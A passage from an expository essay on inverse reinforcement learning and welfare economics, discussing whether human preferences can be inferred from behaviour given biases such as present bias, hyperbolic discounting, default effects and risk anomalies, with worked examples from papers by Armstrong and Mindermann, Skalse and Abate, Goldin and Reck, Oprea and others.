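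Armstrong and Mindermann think the learner could not work out these details from the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are rational. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In another, by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation of behaviour therefore contains information about the person judging as well as the person being judged.

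This important part of the argument is a conjecture. If a sensible explanation turned out to be the shortest of all, the degenerate ones would be only slightly longer, since a short program can build them from it. But even a slight difference matters under this prior, because an extra 20 bits makes an explanation about a million times less probable. The negated explanation is a problem either way, because it takes only two changes of sign to produce. It is therefore almost exactly as long as the original, and which is shorter may depend on incidental features of the programming language.

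The choice of language also matters. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. The length of an explanation's shortest program differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, meaning ones that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But choosing a language because it makes sensible explanations short still requires the missing assumption about what is sensible, which is then built into the language.

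Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations either. Nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, because each degenerate explanation has one trivially simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but it would allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

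### Why more tasks do not help

In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity in IRL. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither the best policy nor the person's ranking of outcomes. The second arises when reward functions that rank outcomes differently lead to the same best policy in a particular environment. A learner can resolve this ambiguity by watching the person in enough different environments, but only if the person always acts optimally.

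When the planner is unknown, more environments don't help. A hundred tasks are equivalent to one large environment in which each state includes a label for the current task, and the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every state. The negated explanation also uses the same planner for every task, so requiring a single planner, as Shah and colleagues do, doesn't rule it out.

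The earlier calculation, in which 50 tasks were enough to estimate b, is consistent with this because the learner was restricted to explanations in which the person likes money and discounts it by the same factor throughout. More data improved the estimate under that assumption, but it can't show that the assumption is right, because other explanations fit every choice just as well.

### Looking inside, and asking other people

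The theorem assumes that the learner sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate what else it might use. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

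An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell a mistake from a preference. One possible procedure calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another calculates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Evidence about how a person decides can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. But the observer also has to know that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and a human brain has no labels, so interpreting its parts requires assumptions too.

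In practice an observer could also watch Alice in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work for a human Alice, but say that anyone who interprets her that way is already assuming a great deal about people. An observer could also ask her, but speech is behaviour, so Christiano's table already contains her answer to every question. To use those answers, the learner has to assume something about when people report their wishes accurately, and even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

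People often work out what a friend wants and notice when the friend is making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to people too, because people must share assumptions that they didn't derive from watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, such as the assumption that a friend doesn't want to miss her own deadline.

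The reply seems right, and it makes the result less bleak. If people share such assumptions, developers could try to build them into a machine, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a small set could infer the rest from data. A machine might also learn the assumptions from how people judge each other, but it would have to assume that those judgments are correct. The same paper cites evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases. If observers all start from the same assumptions, their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right.

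### Which choices count as mistakes

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. The traditional method, *revealed preference*, treats whatever a person chooses as what is best for her. This method gives contradictory answers when her choice depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the date she makes it on.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, respond by keeping only the choices that don't conflict. They say x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Consider someone with b = 0.7 and δ = 1 who can have $110 in 31 days or a smaller payment in 30. In advance, she always chooses to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, she waits only if the smaller payment is below $77. So across these two dates she unambiguously chooses $110 over $70, but their criterion does not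 rank $110 against $100.

Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot show whether a person's advance choice or her later one is the better guide. Letting her decide which one should count doesn't help, because she would have to decide in advance, and the dispute is about whether advance choices deserve priority.

They reserve the word *mistake* for cases where evidence suggests that a person misunderstood her options and she chooses differently when she understands them. American visitors to the UK sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. It is reasonable to disregard that choice and rely on what they do when they are paying attention. Or suppose a person chooses x when she hears the options described, but y when she has to read part of the description. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is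 the better guide to what she prefers.

By this standard, a student who starts late because she underestimates the work is making a mistake, while one who understands the work but puts it off because of present bias has merely made conflicting choices. Asking people which rules they want their choices to follow provides another kind of outside evidence. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which many people whose lottery choices broke a rule they wanted to follow revised those choices when given the chance.

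### Mistaken beliefs that an observer can check

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin are more willing to identify mistakes, although they start from a result much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they argue that even unlimited data on a perfectly rational person's choices would not reveal what makes her better off. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. If her well-being depends on which options she has as well as on what she gets, she might be happiest when death is unavoidable, yet still choose cake whenever she can. Armstrong and Mindermann fit any reward function to her behaviour by changing the planner, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin keep the planner perfect and change what the rewards depend on.

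A person who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and would have been happier if nobody had asked. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that economists have always relied on assumptions that choices can't confirm, and that they might as well pick reasonable ones that also allow for mistakes.

Their method starts with beliefs, because an observer can often check beliefs against facts. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times, and a person prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Her choice is worth $102.50 on average, and the other bet $105. After three tails, she makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped, but if she hasn't seen any flips, she takes the bet with the higher average. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is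 "due" after a run of heads. If she also cares only about the average payout, she must think the chance of tails is above about 54%.

The observer can then use this mistake to learn about her tastes. After three heads, she chooses a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Because she expects tails, her choice shows that she likes oranges more than apples. An observer who thought she knew that heads and tails were equally likely would be puzzled that she gave up a piece of fruit.

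Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, also describe a way to measure the belief exactly. The person names a number q between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a random number r. If r is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands on tails. Otherwise, she wins $1 with probability r if it lands on heads. She does best by setting q equal to the probability she gives to tails. If she names 0.55 after a run of heads, the observer can compare that with the true probability of 0.5.

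All this assumes that the value of money to the bettor doesn't depend on how the coin lands. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since someone could instead claim that she enjoys betting on tails after heads. But it is much weaker than assuming that she is rational, and few people would dispute it. The assumption is less safe for some other bets. For example, an investor with savings in the stock market may bet on a crash because that is when she would most need the money.

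Even a clear mistake may not show what the person wants. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose to do so, but asks for it during labour. She was wrong about her own behaviour, but which choice is the better guide to what she wants depends on the reason. It is the later choice if she had failed to imagine the pain, and the earlier one if she had a problem with self-control.

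### People who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, use a different source of information: people whose choices don't depend on the default. Suppose that 80% of employees join a pension plan when the employer enrols them by default, and 30% join when they have to opt in. The observer sees each employee under only one of these arrangements. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

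1. What employees want doesn't depend on the default.
2. Which default an employee faces is unrelated to how she would choose, as it would be if the employer assigned defaults at random.
3. An employee who would make the same choice under both defaults wants what she chooses.
4. Nobody does the reverse of the default, by joining only when she has to opt in and leaving only when she is already enrolled.

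The 30% who opt in are acting against the default. By the fourth assumption, they would also stay in if the employer enrolled them, so 30% of employees always enrol. Likewise, the 20% who leave when the employer enrols them would not opt in, so 20% never enrol. Under the second assumption, the observer can combine these two figures even though they come from different employees, so the remaining 50% follow the default.

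The consistent choosers therefore make up 50% of employees, and the first and third assumptions imply that their choices show what they want. Among them, 30/(30 + 20) = 60% prefer to enrol. The choices of the other half reveal nothing about what they want, so the share of all employees who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other half do, to 80%, if all of them do.

Without the fourth assumption, the observer learns less. If 10% of employees did the reverse of the default, they would be among both the 30% who opt in and the 20% who opt out. Only 20% would always enrol and 10% would never enrol, so 67% of consistent choosers would prefer to enrol. In general, this share is at least 60%, but the share of all employees who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

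Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees by default in April 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. The table compares the firm with the worked example.

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol: example | Share at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10–100% | 35.0–100% |
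| 1 to 4 | 30–80% | 49.1–85.9% |
| 1 to 4, and default-followers are no keener to enrol than others | 30–60% | 49.1–77.7% |
| 1 to 4, and default-followers are exactly as keen as others | 60% | 77.7% |

Getting a single number for the share of all employees who preferred to enrol requires an assumption about default-followers, whose choices don't reveal what they want. At the firm, in groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of those consistent choosers preferred to enrol, which suggests that default-followers were less keen. When Goldin and Reck assumed that default-followers wanted the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, the estimate was 75.0%. A model in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them gave 69.2%.

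A simpler form could provide more evidence if it makes people less likely to follow the default without changing what they want. Suppose that in the worked example it raises opt-in enrolment from 30% to 36% and lowers default enrolment from 80% to 66%. Another 20% of employees are now consistent choosers. This group is made up of the 6% of all employees who now enrol under either default and the 14% who now enrol under neither, so 30% of the group prefer to enrol. The possible share of all employees who prefer to enrol narrows to 36–66%.

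The third assumption, that consistent choosers want what they choose, matters most for shared errors. Goldin and Reck say it fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults. Present bias needn't cause this. If it only leads people to put off the paperwork, they follow the default until they make an active choice, which may be a good one. But suppose a quarter of those who never enrol, or 5% of all employees, stay out only because they give too much weight to this month's pay. Then 70% rather than 60% of consistent choosers would want to enrol on reflection, and the range for all employees would be 35–85%. The enrolment figures would still be 80% and 30%.

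## What theory says about particular biases and wrong models of people

In the example with 75 now or 100 later, the learner could work out a discount factor because it knew what the money was worth to the person. Records of real choices seldom include this information. Economists studying patience therefore usually have to estimate tastes and discounting from the same choices, and they have worked out in some detail what this requires.

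### Why choices alone do not reveal patience

Their usual tool is the *dynamic discrete choice model*. In each period a person looks at her situation, picks one of several options, receives an immediate reward and moves to a new situation. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, valuing each option at its immediate reward plus δ times the value of what she expects afterwards.

Suppose she can save or spend, and the next period is the last. Then

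ln(P(save)/P(spend)) = u + δF

where u is how much more she enjoys saving than spending today, and F is how much better off saving leaves her next period. If F = 4 and she saves half the time, the left side is 0. A patient person who finds saving unpleasant fits this (δ = 0.95, u = −3.8), and so does someone who ignores the future and doesn't mind saving (δ = 0, u = 0). Every value in between fits too. Watching her in more situations doesn't help if each one brings its own unknown u.

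Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that choices don't identify the discount factor in the general dynamic discrete choice model without further restrictions. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, often with little economic justification.

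The alternative they study is an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some difference between two situations changes the person's future but not her immediate reward. Suppose her employer starts adding to her savings, which raises F from 4 to 6, and assume that saving feels no different today. If she now saves 79% of the time, the left side rises from 0 to 1.33. The unknown u cancels, leaving 2δ = 1.33, so δ = 0.665.

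Abbring and Daljord take an example from research on American prescription-drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of further costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510. A patient who looks ahead cuts back before then if she is close to the threshold late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth the same to her at two different spending levels below the threshold. This seems reasonable, but it could fail if patients who have spent more are sicker and need the drug more.

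In another of their examples, drivers earn points towards a reward each time they buy petrol, and they buy more often as their points accumulate. This pattern shows how they discount the reward, provided that the points don't change the immediate value of a purchase. A driver who enjoys watching her balance approach its target would break that assumption and distort the estimate of her discounting.

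Even a valid restriction may not determine a single discount factor. When the problem runs for many periods, F also depends on δ, so the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three situations and two options in which the same choices fit both δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95. A weak response could mean that someone cares little about large future stakes or cares a lot about small ones. They prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only finitely many discount factors can fit. For some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, only one fits.

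A second restriction can eliminate some of the false solutions, because the true δ has to satisfy both restrictions. Restrictions also make the model testable, since without them it can fit any pattern of choices. If no δ fits the choices under the restrictions, something in the model is wrong.

### Separating present bias from impatience

Present bias adds the unknown factor b. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; manuscript posted in 2025) studies a sophisticated person, who foresees her own bias. It shows that two exclusion restrictions usually narrow the possible values of b and δ to a finite number of pairs.

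The data must cover at least three periods to separate b from δ. In period 2, the person weighs period 3 by b × δ, so those choices reveal only the product. In period 1, she wants her later self to weigh period 3 against period 2 by δ alone, but she knows that her later self will use b × δ. Her choices in period 1 depend on this disagreement, and therefore on b and δ separately.

However, this dependence is weak. Abbring and colleagues simulated people with b = 0.80 and δ = 0.50 in a three-period problem. Their method recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. But when they drew 100 data sets of a million simulated people each, the estimates spread out along the curve b × δ = 0.40. That curve includes b = 1 and δ = 0.40, which describes a person with no present bias. When they fitted a model with ordinary discounting to such data, they got δ = 0.40, which counts all of the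 present bias as impatience. Similarly, a person with b = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 would produce the 0.665 in the savings example.

Something similar may have happened with real data. An earlier study of margarine purchases, which Daljord co-wrote, assumed ordinary discounting and estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week. At that rate, shoppers would give an outcome a year away about 10⁻²⁰ of the weight they give one today. The estimate may therefore reflect present bias, or shoppers who don't think about next week's margarine at all. Abbring and colleagues applied their own method to the same purchases, assuming that the price of one brand doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys another, but those results are not public.

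They think the imprecision arises because exclusion restrictions capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias, only indirectly. They suggest looking for people who pay or volunteer to restrict their own later choices, for example by locking up savings. People who are merely impatient have no reason to do that, but neither do present-biased people who are unaware of their bias, so the approach would detect only those who know about it.

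Under stronger assumptions, Tsubota (2022) shows in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* that changes in a person's behaviour as the horizon approaches can determine b and δ uniquely. The result assumes that the person is sophisticated and that her immediate rewards stay the same over time. It also requires enough pairs of actions or situations with equal immediate rewards, and at least 3J − 1 periods of data, where J is the number of situations (14 periods for five situations).

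In Tsubota's simulations, the estimates were close to the truth on average but varied widely. With 10,000 people observed for 16 periods, a true b of 0.70 and a true δ of 0.75, the mean estimates were 0.701 and 0.759, with standard errors of 0.294 and 0.265. The range within one standard error of the mean for b runs from 0.41, a severe bias, to 0.99, almost no bias. The immediate rewards were much easier to estimate. A coefficient with a true value of −0.2 was estimated at −0.199, with a standard error of 0.004.

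So a learner can sometimes recover tastes well while remaining unsure about the bias. Tsubota's estimator started with the correct form of the reward function and had only two coefficients to find, which helped. But planning for the person without her present bias also requires δ. Neither method estimates how naive a person is, because that depends on what she expects to do later, which her choices don't directly show.

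### The gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what a learner can infer about rewards when it already knows exactly how someone discounts. The learner then doesn't have to estimate b and δ, but another difficulty remains.

In the example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. She can go home without buying, or buy and then go home without exercising. Going home is worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t), so the first three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

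At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she handles the change of mind:

| Type of person | How she decides | What she does | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan that looked best at the start | Buys and exercises | 13 |
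| Naive | Makes the best plan at each step and assumes she will follow it | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would not exercise | Goes home at once | 0 |

With ordinary exponential discounting, these three people would behave identically. Skalse and Abate don't try to settle which type best describes humans, so a learner that knows the discount function still has to choose which type to assume.

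Suppose a naive person also makes random errors, following the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She buys the membership 73% of the time, because the plan looks 1 point better than going home. Once at the gym, she exercises 27% of the time, because exercising then looks 1 point worse. A learner that assumes exponential discounting can explain this by inferring that exercising isn't worth it to her and that she values buying a gym membership at +1. If she does the same with language courses and cookbooks, a pooled prior will predict that she enjoys signing up for things she rarely uses.

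A learner with the correct model can make the same mistake. The table compares the true reward function with another that gives the naive person exactly the same choice probabilities.

| | True rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| How much better buying looks to her than going home | 1 | 1 |
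| How much better exercising looks to her, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted value of exercising, once at the gym | 14 | −1 |

Suppose an assistant tries to correct a person's hyperbolic discounting by not discounting at all. It should urge her to exercise under her true rewards and to go home under the alternative ones. Her behaviour fits both sets of rewards, so the assistant can't tell which is true, however long it watches her.

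Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. Their Theorem 9 covers nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps and in which a person's actions affect what happens next. It applies when the learner wants to plan with exponential discounting that gives the next step a different weight than the person does. For every reward function, there is then another that leads the person to behave the same way but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The learner therefore can't tell which policy is best, even with unlimited data on the person's behaviour. This holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated people.

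Theorem 8 covers discount functions that give the next step the same weight but differ later. It guarantees the problem only in some environments, and the gym is one. With exponential discounting at δ = 0.5, the next step gets a weight of 1/2, as in the hyperbolic formula. But the best policy is still to go home under the true rewards and buy the membership under the alternative ones.

These theorems guarantee that another reward function fits, but not that it is plausible. The alternative in the table requires the person to enjoy paying for a membership. If the learner knew that buying is worth −1 to her and that going home is worth 0 at either point, only the true rewards would fit. If the benefits are worth e, where e is at least 6, exercising has to be worth −1 − e/2 and buying 1.5 − e/12. Setting the value of buying to −1 gives e = 30 and −16 for exercising. Knowing the values of buying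 and going home plays the same role as an exclusion restriction in economics.

Skalse and Abate suggest extending the analysis to risk attitudes through prospect theory. The earlier lottery ticket, a 1% chance of 1,000 that the buyer values at 50, shows what kind of restriction might help. She may overweight small chances, or winning 1,000 may matter to her far more than its size suggests. If she also values a 50% chance of 1,000 at 500, comparing the two cancels the value of the 1,000, provided that it doesn't depend on the odds. If each unit of money up to 500 is also worth the same to her, the ratio of the weights she gives to the two probabilities is 50/500, or 0.1, when it should be 0.02. As with b × δ, a researcher learns only a combination of the two weights and would need more information to find either one.

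### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

So far the learner's model of the person has been accurate, apart from some unknown numbers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, provides a test for when a learner can succeed with a wrong model. Success can mean meeting a strict standard, where the learned reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, or a looser standard, where the two have the same best policies. Suppose a model meets one of these standards when it is correct. It can still meet that standard under a particular kind of error only if the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward function that is equivalent to her own by that standard.

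The Boltzmann model tolerates very little by the strict standard. Only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the ranking of policies:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Shifting rewards between an action's possible results without changing the average.
- *Potential shaping*, which moves rewards earlier or later in a way that exactly offsets the person's discounting.

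Boltzmann behaviour doesn't change under the last two, so the only error a learner can tolerate is one of scale. A learner can't identify β from choices, but it can assume the wrong β and still rank every policy correctly.

Under the looser standard, the errors can take almost any form as long as the person chooses the best available action more often than any other in every situation, and sometimes chooses each of the others. Many human errors fit this condition. But suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the person picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The learner correctly identifies the best option but ranks the worst above the middle one, so it will choose the worst if the best later becomes unavailable.

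A bias that makes a worse option the most popular fails both standards. One example is the confident tone that reduced the better answer's share to 27%. Chan and colleagues give another, in which a simulated person on a grid goes to a nearby reward because she plans at most four steps ahead and can't see a distant one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

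A learner that assumes people always choose optimally and break ties at random cannot account for any errors. If a driver has two equally good routes home and always takes the same one, the learner infers that the other is worse. If she ever takes a bad route when a better one is available, her choice has zero probability under the learner's model.

### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can matter

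Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong the learned reward function can be, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large ones in the reward. Potential shaping explains why this happens with the discount factor. It adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number at all to each situation. Whatever the person gains by arriving somewhere, she pays back on leaving, with interest. The two amounts cancel, so her choices don't change.

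Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95 but the learner assumes 0.94. Her behaviour then fits equally well if the learner adds 0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward it infers, where s is the current situation and s′ is the next. At her true discount factor, these added terms no longer cancel over time, which leaves a penalty of 0.01Φ(s′) for reaching s′. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the penalty is 10, and if it is −1,000, there is a bonus of 10. Her behaviour puts no limit on the size of Φ, so reducing the error in the discount factor doesn't limit the damage.

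Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where their rankings are exact opposites. Making Φ very large in one direction or the other can produce two reward functions that both fit the behaviour but are almost 1 apart. The true reward function must therefore be at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

Wrong beliefs about how the world works cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner thinks that a shortcut succeeds half the time, and infers that trying it is worth 5 to the driver. A reward of 5 for both success and failure would explain that, but so would 1,000 for success and −990 for failure. If the shortcut actually succeeds 51% of the time, trying it is worth 5 under the first explanation and 24.9 under the second.

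These errors do no harm if the machine keeps using the same model in the same environment. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.94 both when it infers the rewards and when it plans will choose the action that the person takes most often, because the two errors cancel. If she is Boltzmann-rational, that action is also the best one. The errors can do harm when the discount factor changes between inference and planning. Correcting present bias requires such a change, since the machine has to interpret her behaviour with one discount function and plan for her with another. So a method that imitates people well may still be unsafe for correcting their mistakes.

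### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a deliberately designed bias can be barely visible in behaviour and still cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. When those assumptions hold, improving the model is worthwhile even though it will never be perfect.

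A choice between two options shows how both can be true. If a person picks A 99.9% of the time, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 implies a gap of 6.9 between the options. If she picks A 99.9999% of the time, the gap doubles to 13.8, even though the two patterns differ in fewer than one choice in a thousand. The difference between the gaps grows without limit as B becomes rarer. But if both options get at least 10% of the choices, an error of one percentage point in her predicted behaviour changes the estimated gap by at most about 0.11.

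The linear bound rests on two assumptions. The first, *strong log-concavity*, requires that the fit to the data gets worse at some minimum rate as the learner's estimate moves away from the best one. This rules out the case where a person almost never picks B, because the fit then hardly changes between a gap of 7 and a gap of 14, and the data give little evidence about which is right. The second assumption is that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues apply their bound to people who misunderstand how their environment works and to people who are short-sighted.

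They also tested the idea in a small gridworld and in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, using both simulated behaviour and data from ten people. As the theory predicted, models closer to how people behaved led to more accurate rewards. This is encouraging for ordinary biases, but it doesn't rule out problems from the specially designed ones, and ten people playing a game is a small sample of human error.

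Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions. They point out that many reward functions fit equally well in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any decision. The distance can also be tiny when two reward functions lead to opposite decisions, for example if A is worth 0.01 more than B under one and 0.01 less under the other.

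The theorems don't contradict each other, because they assume different amounts of knowledge about the rewards. In the gym example, when the learner had no prior information about the rewards, the benefits of exercise could be anywhere from 0 to 30 or more, even with a perfect model of the naive person's discounting. The estimates are much closer if the learner is given the values of buying a membership and of going home, even if its model of her discounting is slightly wrong. With the weight 1/(1 + 0.9t) instead of the correct 1/(1 + t), it estimates the benefits at 31.5 and exercise at −17.6, when the true values are 30 and −16. With 1/(1 + 1.1t), the estimates are 28.9 and −14.8. These errors of 4–10% shrink in proportion to the error in the discount function.

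The sensitivity that Skalse and Abate describe comes largely from leaving the reward function unrestricted, and their framework allows prior knowledge to restrict it. Knowing a few rewards for certain may help someone building such a system more than a slightly better model of human psychology would. The restrictions have to be true, though. A learner that wrongly assumed the membership itself was worth nothing to her would get a precise but wrong answer for the benefits. A linear bound also doesn't help much with a large bias, since a large error in the model still permits a large error in the reward.

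### Short records of long plans

All these theorems assume that the learner has seen enough behaviour to know the person's policy, or at least much of it. Steinhardt and Evans consider the usual case in practice, where it hasn't. Internet services have far more short records of many people than long records of any one person, and it is hard to reconstruct a person's plans from short records.

They illustrate this with election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech, the polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Records of students on a single day would have the same problem. If one student is writing and another isn't, they may want different things or be at different stages of the same plan. Procrastination is especially hard to recognise from such records. Alice,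 in the earlier example, waits until the last of nine days to do her task, so a record that stopped on the eighth day would look just like that of someone who never meant to do it.

Some companies track individuals for years, but mostly online, so they miss the same parts of everyone's life. A service might record a student reading course notes and Wikipedia almost every day. It would be less likely to record that she sat the exam, passed the course and got an internship as a result. A learner given data on her studying but not on what it was for may well infer that she studies for pleasure. Data from more students would strengthen that inference, because their exams are missing too.

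Even a complete record of someone's behaviour may not reveal their preferences if the learner is trained only to predict behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but if it has some detail of her plan wrong and makes two mistakes, it predicts less accurately than the first model. The longer a plan takes to reach its goal, the less accuracy a learner loses by ignoring that goal.

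One objection is that a real person's behaviour contains more clues than this. A student preparing for an exam concentrates on what it will cover, and a model that included her goal could predict this. Steinhardt and Evans think the objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a model that captures the underlying mechanism doesn't always predict better. For many years, the best models for predicting the next word treated text as little more than a chain of words, and models that included grammatical structure did worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner should give extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants, such as what she does on day 100. But identifying those predictions already requires some idea of her goals.

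## Laboratory tests of whether time and risk anomalies are tastes or mistakes

Economists can design laboratory tasks in which one option simply pays more than the other, so that they know the rewards for certain. If people show the usual anomalies of risk or time in such a task, the cause can't be a taste for risk or a dislike of waiting. Several recent experiments use this idea, and economists disagree about what the results mean.

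The anomalies are easy to reproduce, at least for risk. Uri Simonsohn of the behavioural-science blog Data Colada says dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated prospect theory's main patterns. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) offered people a choice between a gamble and a sure amount that was $1 above or below the gamble's average payout. Someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time. In three experiments with about 2,500 people, participants took it 74–78% of the time.

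Present bias depends more on the method and on what is at stake. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. Those experiments often find a present-bias factor b close to 1, which means little or no bias. Because money is a poor test of present bias, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people schedule tedious work. They found considerably more present bias about effort than about money.

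### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with *deterministic mirrors*. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for sure, or $2.50. Oprea described both to participants using the same 100 boxes, 10 containing $25 and 90 empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while the mirror paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100.

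The lottery's value to someone depends on how she feels about risk, but the mirror is worth $2.50 to anyone who wants money, so a person who pays $4 for it loses $1.50. A mirror is therefore a task with a known reward, like those Shah and colleagues use to learn a person's planner. Treating the reward as known still requires the normative assumption that people prefer more money to less.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. Oprea randomised the order, so about half started with the lotteries and the rest with the mirrors. Ten of the lotteries offered a gain or loss of $25 with a probability between 10% and 90%. Participants worked down a list, and in each row they chose between the lottery or mirror and a sure amount that changed by $1 per row. The row where they switched gave their valuation. One participant in five received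 a bonus based on one of these choices.

Prospect theory predicts a *fourfold pattern* in which people overvalue unlikely gains, undervalue likely gains, pay too much to avoid unlikely losses, and pay too little to avoid likely ones. Oprea found this pattern in the lotteries and found it 97% as strong in the mirrors. The median participant gave the same answer for the lottery and the mirror in all 12 tasks.

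The other two lotteries measured loss aversion. Participants could refuse or accept a 50% chance of losing $10 (or $15) and a 50% chance of winning an amount that rose from row to row. In these lotteries, they acted as if losses counted 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains. Someone who refuses until the gain reaches $15 may hate losing $10. But in the mirror, 50 boxes containing $14 and 50 containing −$10 pay their average of $2 for sure, so refusing means giving up $2 with no possibility of a loss. Participants still refused sure gains like this, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

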